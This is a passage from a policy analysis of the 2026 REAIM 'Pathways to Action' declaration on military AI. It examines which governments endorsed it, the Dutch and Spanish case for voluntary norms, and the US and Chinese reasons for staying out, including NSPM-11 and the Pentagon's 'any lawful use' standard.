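| Africa | Morocco | Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal |

European states, not counting Türkiye and the Caucasus, made up 54% of the endorsers in 2023 and 62% in 2026. Support in the Middle East has disappeared. Of the eight Arab governments that endorsed the Call to Action, only Morocco endorsed "Pathways to Action". Four African countries endorsed each document, but only Morocco endorsed both.

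Press reports name eleven of the 61 Seoul endorsers. Daum listed South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan and Ukraine, The Readable added Australia, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada added Canada. Ten of the eleven, all but the United States, endorsed again in 2026. This sample overstates the Seoul group's continued support because reporters tend to name the best-known countries.

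At least 15 governments besides the United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint but had not endorsed "Pathways to Action" by July. The Blueprint had 61 endorsers and "Pathways to Action" had 45, so 16 governments, including the United States, would be missing from the later list even if all 45 had endorsed both. The number is higher if any of the 45 had not endorsed the Blueprint.

### The allies that did not endorse

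NATO has 32 members, and 24 of them are on the Spanish list. The eight that are not are:

- the United States
- Estonia
- Latvia
- Lithuania
- Poland
- Slovakia
- Montenegro
- North Macedonia

All eight had endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. Three other members, Albania, Hungary and Iceland, endorsed in 2026 but not in 2023. Counting today's 32 NATO members in both years, the number of endorsers fell from 29 to 24. Among the 27 EU members, it fell from 24 to 22. The five that did not endorse in 2026 were the three Baltic states, Poland and Slovakia.

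Countries bordering Russia were split. Finland and Norway endorsed the declaration, as did Ukraine, which Russia is attacking, but Poland and the Baltic states did not. Feeling threatened by Russia therefore does not by itself explain which countries endorsed. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, all American allies outside NATO, endorsed even though the United States did not. Attendees told Waldersee that tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitate, but the report does not name those countries.

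Some governments may be missing from the list because they skipped the summit or were still consulting their ministries, not because they refused to join. The Spanish accounts do not give attendance by country, so Poland's position, for example, is unclear. North Macedonia's is clearer, because its defence minister was among the five ministers who met Robles during the summit. Of the five countries they represented, only Kenya is on the list.

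### Some less expected endorsers

Ukraine endorsed the declaration while fighting a war in which its forces use AI-enabled drones. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, endorsed it even though India, its hostile neighbour, did not. Both countries had endorsed once before, when they supported the Blueprint in Seoul. Their support shows that a country can endorse while at war or facing a nuclear-armed rival, though the declaration requires little.

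Türkiye endorsed in 2023 and again in 2026, despite its caution about autonomous weapons at the UN. In November 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, voted on a resolution that expressed concern about such weapons and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Boulanin's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*. Türkiye abstained, as did China, which had endorsed the Call to Action nine months earlier. Evidently a government can accept general language about responsible military AI and still be wary of a UN process that might lead to rules on particular weapons.

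Several of the newcomers want much stricter rules than REAIM offers. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines argued in 2023 that the CCW's expert group should begin negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Boulanin. None of the four had endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023. In March 2023, GCSP asked whether countries seeking a complete ban, including Austria, South Africa and states in Latin America and the Caribbean, would take part in REAIM's work. By 2026, Austria, Panama and the Philippines had endorsed "Pathways to Action", while Cuba and South Africa had not.

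Kenya was also not among the endorsers in 2023. It co-hosted the Seoul summit and will host the next summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027.

### Countries on neither list

India, Israel, Brazil, South Africa and New Zealand endorsed neither the Call to Action nor "Pathways to Action". There is clear evidence that India and Israel withheld their support deliberately, at least in 2024. Both attended the Seoul summit and opted not to sign the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. A year earlier, India had voted against the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Israel had abstained.

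New Zealand is harder to classify. Australia, Canada and Britain, its closest security partners apart from the United States, endorsed in both years. New Zealand, Brazil and South Africa neither opposed the UN resolution nor abstained, so the vote is no reason to group them with India and Israel.

Of the six Gulf monarchies, Kuwait and Qatar endorsed the Call to Action, but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Oman did not. None of the six endorsed "Pathways to Action". Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had also abstained in the First Committee.

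## The endorsers' case for a voluntary declaration

After the summit, Just Security reported that no state had officially explained why it had or had not endorsed "Pathways to Action". The case for the declaration therefore has to come from speeches, parliamentary papers and official web pages. Most of these are Dutch or Spanish, and both governments had an interest in the summit's success because they helped to run it. Both wanted more AI in their own armed forces, along with some common practice on how to use it.

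### Armed forces are already adopting AI

In *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, Boswijk (2026), the Dutch state secretary for defence, told legislators and clergy about his visit to an underground command post in Ukraine's Dnipro region. AI systems there processed live drone footage, identified potential targets and calculated the probability of success. The unit estimated that killing one Russian soldier now cost it $969 on average, while Russia spent roughly $58,000 to recruit, train, equip and deploy one. Boswijk concluded that AI helps a smaller democracy defend itself against a much larger enemy, but he was uneasy that the screens showed the cost of fighting and not the cost of a human life.

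In *Speech by David van Weel at the AI Summit Brainport 2025*, the Dutch foreign minister drew a similar lesson from the tank (Van Weel, 2025). He said that Britain and France used tanks first but failed to work out how best to use them, while Germany worked this out and benefited in 1940. He called adopting AI a necessity and summed up Dutch policy as "accelerate safely". His example supports the declaration more strongly than he spelled out, because Germany's advantage came largely from training and doctrine, both of which the declaration addresses.

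Spain made much the same case. In a speech printed in Revista Española de Defensa, López Calderón, the chief of defence staff, spoke of using AI to maintain "superiority over the adversary". González reported that Defence Minister Robles wanted to "maximize the role of the Armed Forces" while insisting on ethics.

Just Security disputed the urgency, blaming marketing for a "fabricated fear of falling behind" and pointing out that many AI products lack evidence that they work as their makers promise. The criticism of the ministers' enthusiasm is fair, but it strengthens the case for most of the declaration, because ministries that buy unproven software in a hurry have more reason to test it before soldiers rely on it.

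### The law applies but leaves questions open

The endorsers agree that existing law covers military AI. In May 2026 the Dutch defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, told two members of parliament that humanitarian law applies in full (*Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini*, Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026).

The law is difficult to apply. For example, it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it does not specify how long an officer must examine a target that software has suggested, or how many errors in a thousand images a ministry may accept. Boswijk said he did not want a soldier to face a reprimand because the rules were unclear, and he hoped REAIM would move "from principles to workable criteria". The declaration contains no such criteria, but its endorsers recommend ways for each state to develop them,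 such as tests and risk assessments, and to compare the results with others.

López Calderón described NATO's principles for responsible use, which include traceability, reliability and the reduction of bias, as mandatory for any AI system within the alliance. For the 24 endorsers that belong to NATO, the declaration therefore adds detail to existing commitments. It could matter more to some of the other 21, such as Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan. Horowitz and Kahn warned that states were deploying AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any" and had no opportunity to learn from each other's experience.

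### Fewer accidents and fewer misunderstandings

Brekelmans told the summit that everything starts with trust. He said soldiers and developers need to trust a system, and states need to trust each other. He thought this trust required training under realistic conditions and shared doctrines that make human control easier.

An armed force can get some of these benefits by itself. If the Dutch army finds in a trial that its software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in snow, it can correct the fault or keep the system out of winter operations. This is the strongest part of the endorsers' case because it holds even if no rival takes part. Brekelmans called the competitive pressure a prisoner's dilemma, but told Waldersee that the speed of Russia and China also made work on responsible use more urgent.

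Preventing misunderstandings between rivals is harder. Closing the Seoul summit, South Korea's foreign minister named unintended escalation during conflict as one of the risks of military AI (Cho, 2024, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). South Korea shares a heavily fortified border with North Korea, which is not among the endorsers.

Other pairs of countries with tense relations are also split, as Pakistan and India are. Armenia endorsed the declaration, for example, but Azerbaijan did not. However, Greece and Türkiye, NATO allies with a long dispute over the Aegean, both endorsed it. A government can still publish its policies, which may help a little, but its rival has no particular reason to believe them.

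### Why a voluntary text, and why companies

In 2023 members of the Dutch parliament asked why the government had not used the summit in The Hague to commit states to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The government replied that it had chosen a broad and inclusive approach (Tweede Kamer, 2023). It had wanted to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda and improve understanding of it.

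By December 2025 the government was more specific. In a letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), Brekelmans and van Weel gave three reasons why international regulation was difficult:

- States have diverging geopolitical interests.
- New applications appear quickly.
- The technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

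Software that counts lorries in a port, for example, can also count them in a military convoy, so a ban on the software would affect both uses. The Dutch ministers preferred to bring governments, companies and researchers together to share knowledge and develop common frameworks. They also told parliament that this coordinating role increased the country's diplomatic and strategic influence.

A voluntary text can also be agreed quickly, since it needs neither ratification nor consensus. The endorsers call REAIM an "agile" platform in the declaration, and van Weel compared its work to safety belts that states can adjust. REAIM has produced three documents in three years. The CCW's group of experts on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2016 according to the ministers' letter, was still trying to agree on the elements of a possible instrument ten years later.

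The comparison makes REAIM look better than it should, because the CCW group has the harder job of finding wording that every member can accept. REAIM has also had delays. Its organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, according to RSIS, which thought the process had lost some momentum as a result.

Dutch ministers described the wider debate on military AI and the CCW's work on autonomous weapons as separate and complementary, and their government did not offer REAIM as a substitute for law. The Netherlands chaired the CCW group from 2024 to 2026 and sponsored two UN resolutions on military AI with South Korea. Ucelay, who closed the summit for Spain, wanted a continuing dialogue between REAIM and the UN. This helps explain how Austria and the Philippines could endorse a voluntary declaration while also wanting a treaty.

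The endorsers also argue that REAIM's format lets companies take part. Suppliers' decisions about a system's design, training data and support after delivery affect how reliable it is in the field. Harjani noted that the private sector is often absent from multilateral talks. In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a closed meeting with industry representatives before launching their voluntary guidelines for suppliers. Contributors to the guidelines included Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. UNIDIR has told other companies that they can contribute without endorsing the result or accepting any binding commitment. This makes it easy for companies to join, but they can just as easily ignore the guidelines afterwards.

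### Why some endorsers do not want a human to trigger every weapon

Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, rejected the "human in the loop" rule partly because conventional weapons already break it. A sailor who lays a naval mine, for example, does not choose which ship sets it off.

A week before the summit, the Dutch member of parliament Erkens told a committee that Russia and Ukraine were both using AI to guide loitering munitions, drones that circle before they attack, during the last phase of flight (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026). This lets the drones get around electronic jamming. If the law required an operator to approve the strike in the final seconds, the enemy could disable the weapon by cutting its radio link. Erkens praised the focus on human control but warned against naivety, and asked whether the Netherlands was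 restricting its own companies unnecessarily.

If nobody can intervene at the end, people have to make the important decisions earlier. Engineers decide what the software may treat as a target, and testers establish how often it is wrong. Lawyers approve or reject the weapon, a commander chooses where and when to use it, and an operator launches it. Ermert reported that Van der Vlugt wanted clear responsibility along this whole chain and throughout the system's life. Suppose a drone hit a school bus after losing contact with its operator. Investigators could ask whether anyone had tested the software on buses, and whether the commander knew that the road was in civilian use. Under a rule about who pulls the trigger, they would focus mainly on the operator, who may have done nothing wrong.

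This approach has two weaknesses. First, when many people share responsibility, each may feel little of it, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove any one of them guilty. Good records and a clear chain of command are then very important. Second, engineers cannot foresee everything. An operator watching the final approach might see a soldier raise a white flag that the designers had never trained the software to recognise.

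The Netherlands has not adopted van der Vlugt's wording. Boswijk said in August 2026 that the government's standpoint was "to keep human beings in the loop". In the same speech he said that if a system fails, the people who "designed, approved, and deployed it" are accountable, which is very close to van der Vlugt's view. He was also impressed that Ukrainian troops had retaken a position using only ground robots and drones. These statements are compatible if "in the loop" means that people make decisions at some stage, but not if it means that someone approves every shot.

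In its closing statement, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further than the declaration, asking that people stay responsible and in control throughout, above all when force is involved. The declaration lets human involvement vary with the circumstances, so both governments could endorse it. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell from a government's endorsement what it will let its weapons do.

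### Going on without the great powers

Horowitz and Kahn wrote that after A Coruña the middle powers could either take REAIM forward themselves or scale it back and wait for Washington's new approach to the world to become clearer. Waiting "would be a mistake", they wrote, because armed forces are introducing AI now. They argued that the United States and China should always be invited, but that the middle powers "should not worry" about how far the two take part. Middle powers had started REAIM and hosted every summit.

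In their view, REAIM could still help other countries build expertise and agree on rules without the great powers. It could also take over some of the training and assistance that states used to provide under the US-led Political Declaration. They valued it for connecting UN diplomats, who often concentrate on restrictions, with armed forces that want to know how to use AI safely and effectively. Harjani and his colleague Mei Ching Liu also thought middle powers could sustain REAIM, although the fall in endorsements worried them.

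The obvious objection is that rules made without the leading military AI powers cover only the states that matter least, and that a voluntary text may not bind even them. Some of the best support for this objection comes from the Dutch government. Boswijk told his audience in Rome that a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, hold more and more of the most advanced AI. When the two members of parliament asked Yeşilgöz-Zegerius whether the Netherlands should set its own standards for military AI, she replied that new agreements can be effective only if the states developing state-of-the-art AI take part.

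The force of the objection depends on what REAIM is for. It can do very little to slow a race between the United States and China if neither takes part. It can do more to prevent accidents, since any country that uses the weapons can have them, and the endorsers include Ukraine, which uses drones on an enormous scale. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and South Korea are among the world's larger arms exporters, so better testing in those countries could also benefit their customers.

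Endorsers that buy American software could also require tests in their contracts, which would influence American companies without the US government's endorsement. A small country would have trouble getting a supplier whose main customer is the Pentagon to agree to this. Several countries buying together and requiring the same tests would have a better chance.

### The Nairobi summit

Nobody had announced a fourth summit when the A Coruña summit ended. On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027. It will be the first African host, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*. Kenya organised REAIM's African consultations in 2024 and 2025. Boswijk said the Netherlands would co-host again.

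Philip Thigo, the Kenyan ambassador who spoke at the announcement in Geneva, promised a summit on implementation. He expected discussions about regional capabilities, institutional preparation, and standards for how governments deal with private technology providers. Those standards would be especially useful to countries that buy military software abroad and have few specialists to check suppliers' claims.

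Harjani advised Kenya not to make another outcome document the main aim, and suggested three alternatives. Working groups could write guidelines on particular problems, a permanent forum could bring in the private sector, and broader regional consultations could help more states build expertise. He took the idea of working groups from the Political Declaration, whose members set up three in November 2024, on assurance, accountability and oversight. Work on the Political Declaration stopped shortly afterwards.

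He also thought Kenya had to explain what REAIM offers now that the UN General Assembly discusses military AI too. He argued that REAIM could build consensus on subjects unsuited to the Assembly, such as AI's effect on military decision-making or the use of testing to support regulation. He wrote that the UN Secretary-General's report and three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026 had not yet produced specific areas of consensus.

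Harjani's advice is consistent with the endorsers' case. If the value of REAIM lies in shared practice, a good common test for target-recognition software would be more useful than a fourth list of recommendations. But working groups would need staff and money between summits, and he and Liu had observed that states are wary of paying for new bodies. An outcome document costs less, and critics can still hold governments to it.

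A working group could work on a database of incidents involving military AI. Ermert reported a hope in A Coruña that states might agree on one. The group would first have to define what counts as an incident, and then persuade armed forces to report failures that an enemy could exploit.

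## The United States' case for not endorsing

The US government does not appear to have publicly explained why it did not endorse the A Coruña declaration. Waldersee reported that it had opted out, but quoted no American explanation. Readers have to infer the government's reasons from what the Trump administration has said about military AI elsewhere.

In the four months before the summit, the administration opposed a UN resolution on military AI, published an AI strategy for its armed forces and issued a new National Defense Strategy. These actions make the refusal unsurprising, but none of them addressed the A Coruña text, so the United States may have had a narrower reason, such as dislike of one paragraph or a quarrel with European governments.

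### The Political Declaration, 2023 to 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the United States was one of REAIM's main supporters. On 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit, it launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

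The Political Declaration is not legally binding either, and most of its ten measures are similar to those in "Pathways to Action". It calls on states to take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within international law. They should give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" and test it for those uses throughout its life. Their defence staff should be able to audit its data and design. Users should be trained well enough not to trust it too readily, and senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons.

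Some of the measures are fairly technical. For example, if a system keeps learning after delivery, states should make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded. If a drone's recognition software retrained itself on footage from each mission, engineers would have to check that the latest version still recognised a red cross on the roof of a vehicle. Armed forces should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that starts to behave in unintended ways.

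Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon policy official, said that the Political Declaration would create a community in which states could exchange best practices. The Biden administration held only one plenary meeting of the endorsing states, in March 2024, where they formed three working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and his administration halted the work in 2025.

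It is less clear whether the United States still stands by the Political Declaration. It does not seem to have withdrawn, and Harjani described the halt as a "pause". But American diplomats no longer mention the Political Declaration where one would expect them to. In autumn 2025 they told the UN twice that their country sets the "gold standard" for military AI. On one of those occasions they cited the first military policy on autonomy in weapons and the first ethical principles for military AI, but not the Political Declaration, although its 47 endorsers would have made it an obvious third example. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security does not mention it either. The Political Declaration is probably best described as dormant, since Washington has neither renounced its ten measures nor done anything visible to promote them.

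### What the administration has said since

The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, is one of two statements to the General Assembly's First Committee that are the best primary sources for the American position before the summit. In it, the delegation called efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" counterproductive. The delegation said that AI governance had to respect national sovereignty and that the United States would resist "unnecessary restrictions that could hinder progress". It also argued that secure and reliable AI would reduce unintentional harm in war by giving commanders a better picture of what was happening around them.

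In early November the committee voted on a mildly worded resolution about military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and authorised a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but this time it was one of five states that voted against.

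The United States' *Explanation of vote* is mostly about where the resolution might lead. The delegation said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control over AI and over America's "warfighters". It argued that letting the UN settle how AI develops would hold back innovation and be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". But it also said it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN, so the US refusal to endorse its declaration three months later needs some further explanation.

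Part of the United States' case appears in two strategy documents from early 2026. On 9 January the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, released its AI strategy. Just Security found that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". In the new National Defense Strategy, the administration called the rules-based international order a "cloud-castle" abstraction. Trump had recently said he did not "need international law". Just Security concluded that the administration was not interested in building international norms or helping others put responsible AI into practice.

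The administration's objections to international AI rules go back to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the plan's complaints about "burdensome regulations", influence by Chinese companies, and vague "codes of conduct" that promote "cultural agendas". The complaint about vague codes is perhaps the closest any of these documents comes to describing REAIM. The other complaints fit poorly, since "Pathways to Action" imposes no regulations and China also refused to endorse it.

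The administration's position became more nuanced later in 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, and said that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. Accidents with military AI seem to be a real-world harm, though Helberg did not mention them.

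On 25 June, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the AI supply chain, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He told the audience that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the nine had also endorsed "Pathways to Action".

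The administration does not object to international declarations on AI in general. It signs them when it has chosen the partners and the subject suits it. Trump's agreement with Xi Jinping in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI also suggests that even military AI is open to discussion. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a comparison of national policies from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, describes the American position as having moved from multilateral leadership to a "more isolationist" one, though "selective" would be more accurate by the end of 2026.

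### What "any lawful use" allows

"Any lawful use" is the phrase in the January strategy with the clearest practical effect. Companies that sell AI models usually attach conditions, such as a ban on using them to build weapons. The Pentagon now wanted its suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A company that agreed would give up its own list of forbidden uses, leaving the law as the only limit in the contract.

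This still rules out many uses. An officer may not use a model to plan an attack on civilians, because the law of war forbids the attack itself, and an agency may not use one for surveillance that American law prohibits.

The Pentagon may use a supplier's product for anything the law does not prohibit, including uses for which the supplier considers it unfit. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so a supplier could not stop the Pentagon from using its model in one. The law of war would still require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and take feasible precautions. But as the endorsers of the A Coruña declaration also found, these duties do not set an acceptable error rate or a required number of tests. Just Security called the standard "relatively unspecific".

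The main difference in approach from "Pathways to Action" is that the endorsers, who also start from existing law, add practices that the law does not clearly require, such as audit trails, incident reports and a familiarisation phase for operators. A government could adopt all of these practices and still require its suppliers to allow "any lawful use", because that standard only stops companies from insisting on restrictions beyond those in the law.

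In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits from its Pentagon contract, which barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The Pentagon turned to other suppliers. In September many federal agencies were still using Claude in some way, and the dispute was in federal court.

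The government's central concern is reasonable. Voters can remove a president but not the managers of a software company, and an armed force can't rely on a system, such as air-defence software, if a supplier that disapproves of an operation might switch it off during a war. But a contractual limit agreed in advance is different from a hidden off-switch. A supplier may also know better than the customer where its model fails, and a limit on autonomous weapons can reflect that knowledge as well as moral objections.

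In June, Trump made the government's view general policy in a White House memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it.

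Two former officials assessed the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum settled who controls a deployed system but left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wanted Congress to write the main limits into law. Michael Horowitz, who worked on Pentagon policy under Biden, asked how the United States would benefit from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

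Nguyen's question matters for the whole "any lawful use" standard. If the department using the software also decides which uses are lawful, the standard restrains it only as much as its own lawyers do until a court or Congress intervenes. Courts are also a slow remedy for disputes over targeting decisions in a war abroad.

### What rules remain at home

The American claim to a "gold standard" rests largely on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. In its summary of the 2023 version, the department also said that a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Those who authorise or operate it must take appropriate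 care and follow the law of war.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. "Appropriate" depends on the situation, much as human involvement does in paragraph 12 of the A Coruña declaration. Having an officer decide only when to switch the system on might be enough for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, but it would be hard to justify for a drone hunting individual fighters in a town.

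The directive also has a limited scope. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It covers a drone that picks its own target, but apparently not software that gives an officer a list of suggested targets, unless the software forms part of a weapon, even though people may die if the list is wrong. Much of the argument at REAIM is about this kind of software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

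The directive's future is uncertain. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 version is the latest whose contents are known. Horowitz had expected an update anyway and thought one made sense given how fast the technology had changed, but he said that everything depended on its substance. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a limited revision, since people still disagree about what an "autonomous weapon" is. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

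NSPM-11 contains safeguards too. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), orders standard methods for it and plans a test range for national security uses. It also provides for a training curriculum to teach staff what AI can and cannot do.

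Observers disagreed about how much this was worth. Klare thought the administration had become more cautious after its earlier hands-off approach. EPIC, an American privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, which the memorandum formally replaced, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the new policy.

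Horowitz also welcomed the emphasis on commanders' accountability, but the memorandum's accountability section is narrow. It makes commanders answerable for "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of American citizens. They do not cover civilians in a war zone. The memorandum's opening mentions precise operations that minimise harm to civilians as a benefit of AI, but sets no separate duty. Commanders' responsibility for such harm still comes from the law of war and military law.

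Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones Vincent reported include choosing a commander, creating career fields for robotics and consulting Congress about the command's powers, but not testing or the revised directive. A one-page memo about setting up a headquarters would not necessarily cover either, but the command will need clear rules by the time it starts work.

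### How well the case fits REAIM

The American rules overlap with the declaration that Washington refused, and with the one it launched in 2023.

| Subject | Political Declaration, 2023 | Pathways to Action, 2026 | American rules and policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Take steps such as legal reviews | Conduct legal reviews | Use weapons in accordance with the law of war |
| Testing | Test for well-defined uses throughout a system's life | Link each system to the uses for which testers validated it | Test AI systems; test weapons under realistic conditions |
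| Human role | Train people to make informed judgements | Decision support should not replace human judgement | Design weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Faults | Be able to disengage or deactivate a system | Report incidents | Be able to monitor a system and correct it |
| Other states | Exchange best practices | Share policies, consider visits and crisis communication | Share findings on foreign AI threats with allies, as appropriate |

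The substance of most recommendations therefore cannot have been a serious obstacle. The president ordered the same kind of testing four months later, which makes it difficult to argue that testing stifles innovation. The difference is bigger in the last row. The A Coruña text recommends that governments explain their policies to each other, including to rivals, where national security allows. NSPM-11 provides for sharing information with allies and partners about threats from other countries' AI.

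The sovereignty objection also does not apply well to REAIM, which is not a UN body and has no power over its participants. The declaration's recommendations are only invitations. The October 2025 statement objected to "other global bodies" as well as the UN, but the danger it described was centralised control, which REAIM has no means of exercising.

Supporters of the American position can reply that voluntary norms harden into rules, and that the process is easier to stop early. REAIM's recent history gives them some evidence, since an idea from a voluntary summit became a regular item on the UN's agenda in less than two years. Soon after the Seoul summit, its co-hosts took the subject to the General Assembly. The resulting resolution led to a report in which the UN Secretary-General recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The 2025 resolution then provided for the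 three-day meeting in Geneva. According to Just Security, this appeared to prepare the way for an open-ended working group, a formal UN body that any member state can join.

The A Coruña declaration cites both of these resolutions. The United States had voted against the second only three months earlier, which would have given American officials an easy reason to refuse to endorse the declaration.

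Norms can also gain legal force. The law already requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions to protect civilians, and lawyers arguing about what is feasible look at what armed forces do. If dozens of countries tested target-recognition software in every environment where they used it, a court might eventually ask why another country had not. Over a longer period, a practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it can become customary international law, which binds states that never signed anything.

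These are real possibilities, but they don't justify language like "gross violation of national sovereignty". A treaty binds only the states that join it, and General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. A state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. The United States could have endorsed the declaration and still refused at each later step towards a binding rule.

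Refusing to endorse also has a drawback on the administration's own terms. If norms do harden, the governments that help write them have the most influence over their content. The Biden administration used that influence in 2023, when it wrote the Political Declaration's ten measures itself and based them on existing American policy. "Pathways to Action" no longer mentions that declaration. Other governments can continue to develop the norms in Nairobi, and the United States will have less say in them if it again sends a small delegation and does not endorse the result.

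Staying out is a mistake if Washington wants good international practice, but it may work quite well if the aim is to keep any norm weak. Just Security judged that the American change of position had made a global norm harder to achieve, partly because so much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States.

The "gold standard" argument can also support either decision. A country that already meets high standards gives up little by endorsing a modest text, but it also gains little, and critics can quote the text against it after an accident. National rules are more convenient for a government because it can change them. The administration was preparing to do so at the time of the summit. According to the Arms Control Association, the January order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. Washington most plausibly refused because it did not want to affirm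 international language on human judgement and testing in February while it was still deciding how much of its own language to keep, though this is an inference.

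## China's case for not endorsing

China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 but declined to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul in 2024 and "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña in 2026. Its government does not appear to have publicly explained either refusal. The newest paper listed in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's collection of policy documents, dates from September 2025, more than four months before the A Coruña summit.

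Chinese officials have nevertheless said a great deal about military AI, and their stated policy has barely changed since 2021. This makes it harder to explain why China gave its endorsement once and then refused it twice.

### The nuclear wording in Seoul

Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation to Seoul, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, said that China wanted countries to agree through dialogue on how to regulate military AI and to build an "open, just and effective mechanism". That description would nearly fit REAIM itself, so it does not explain why China refused to endorse. Fortune (2024) reported that the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

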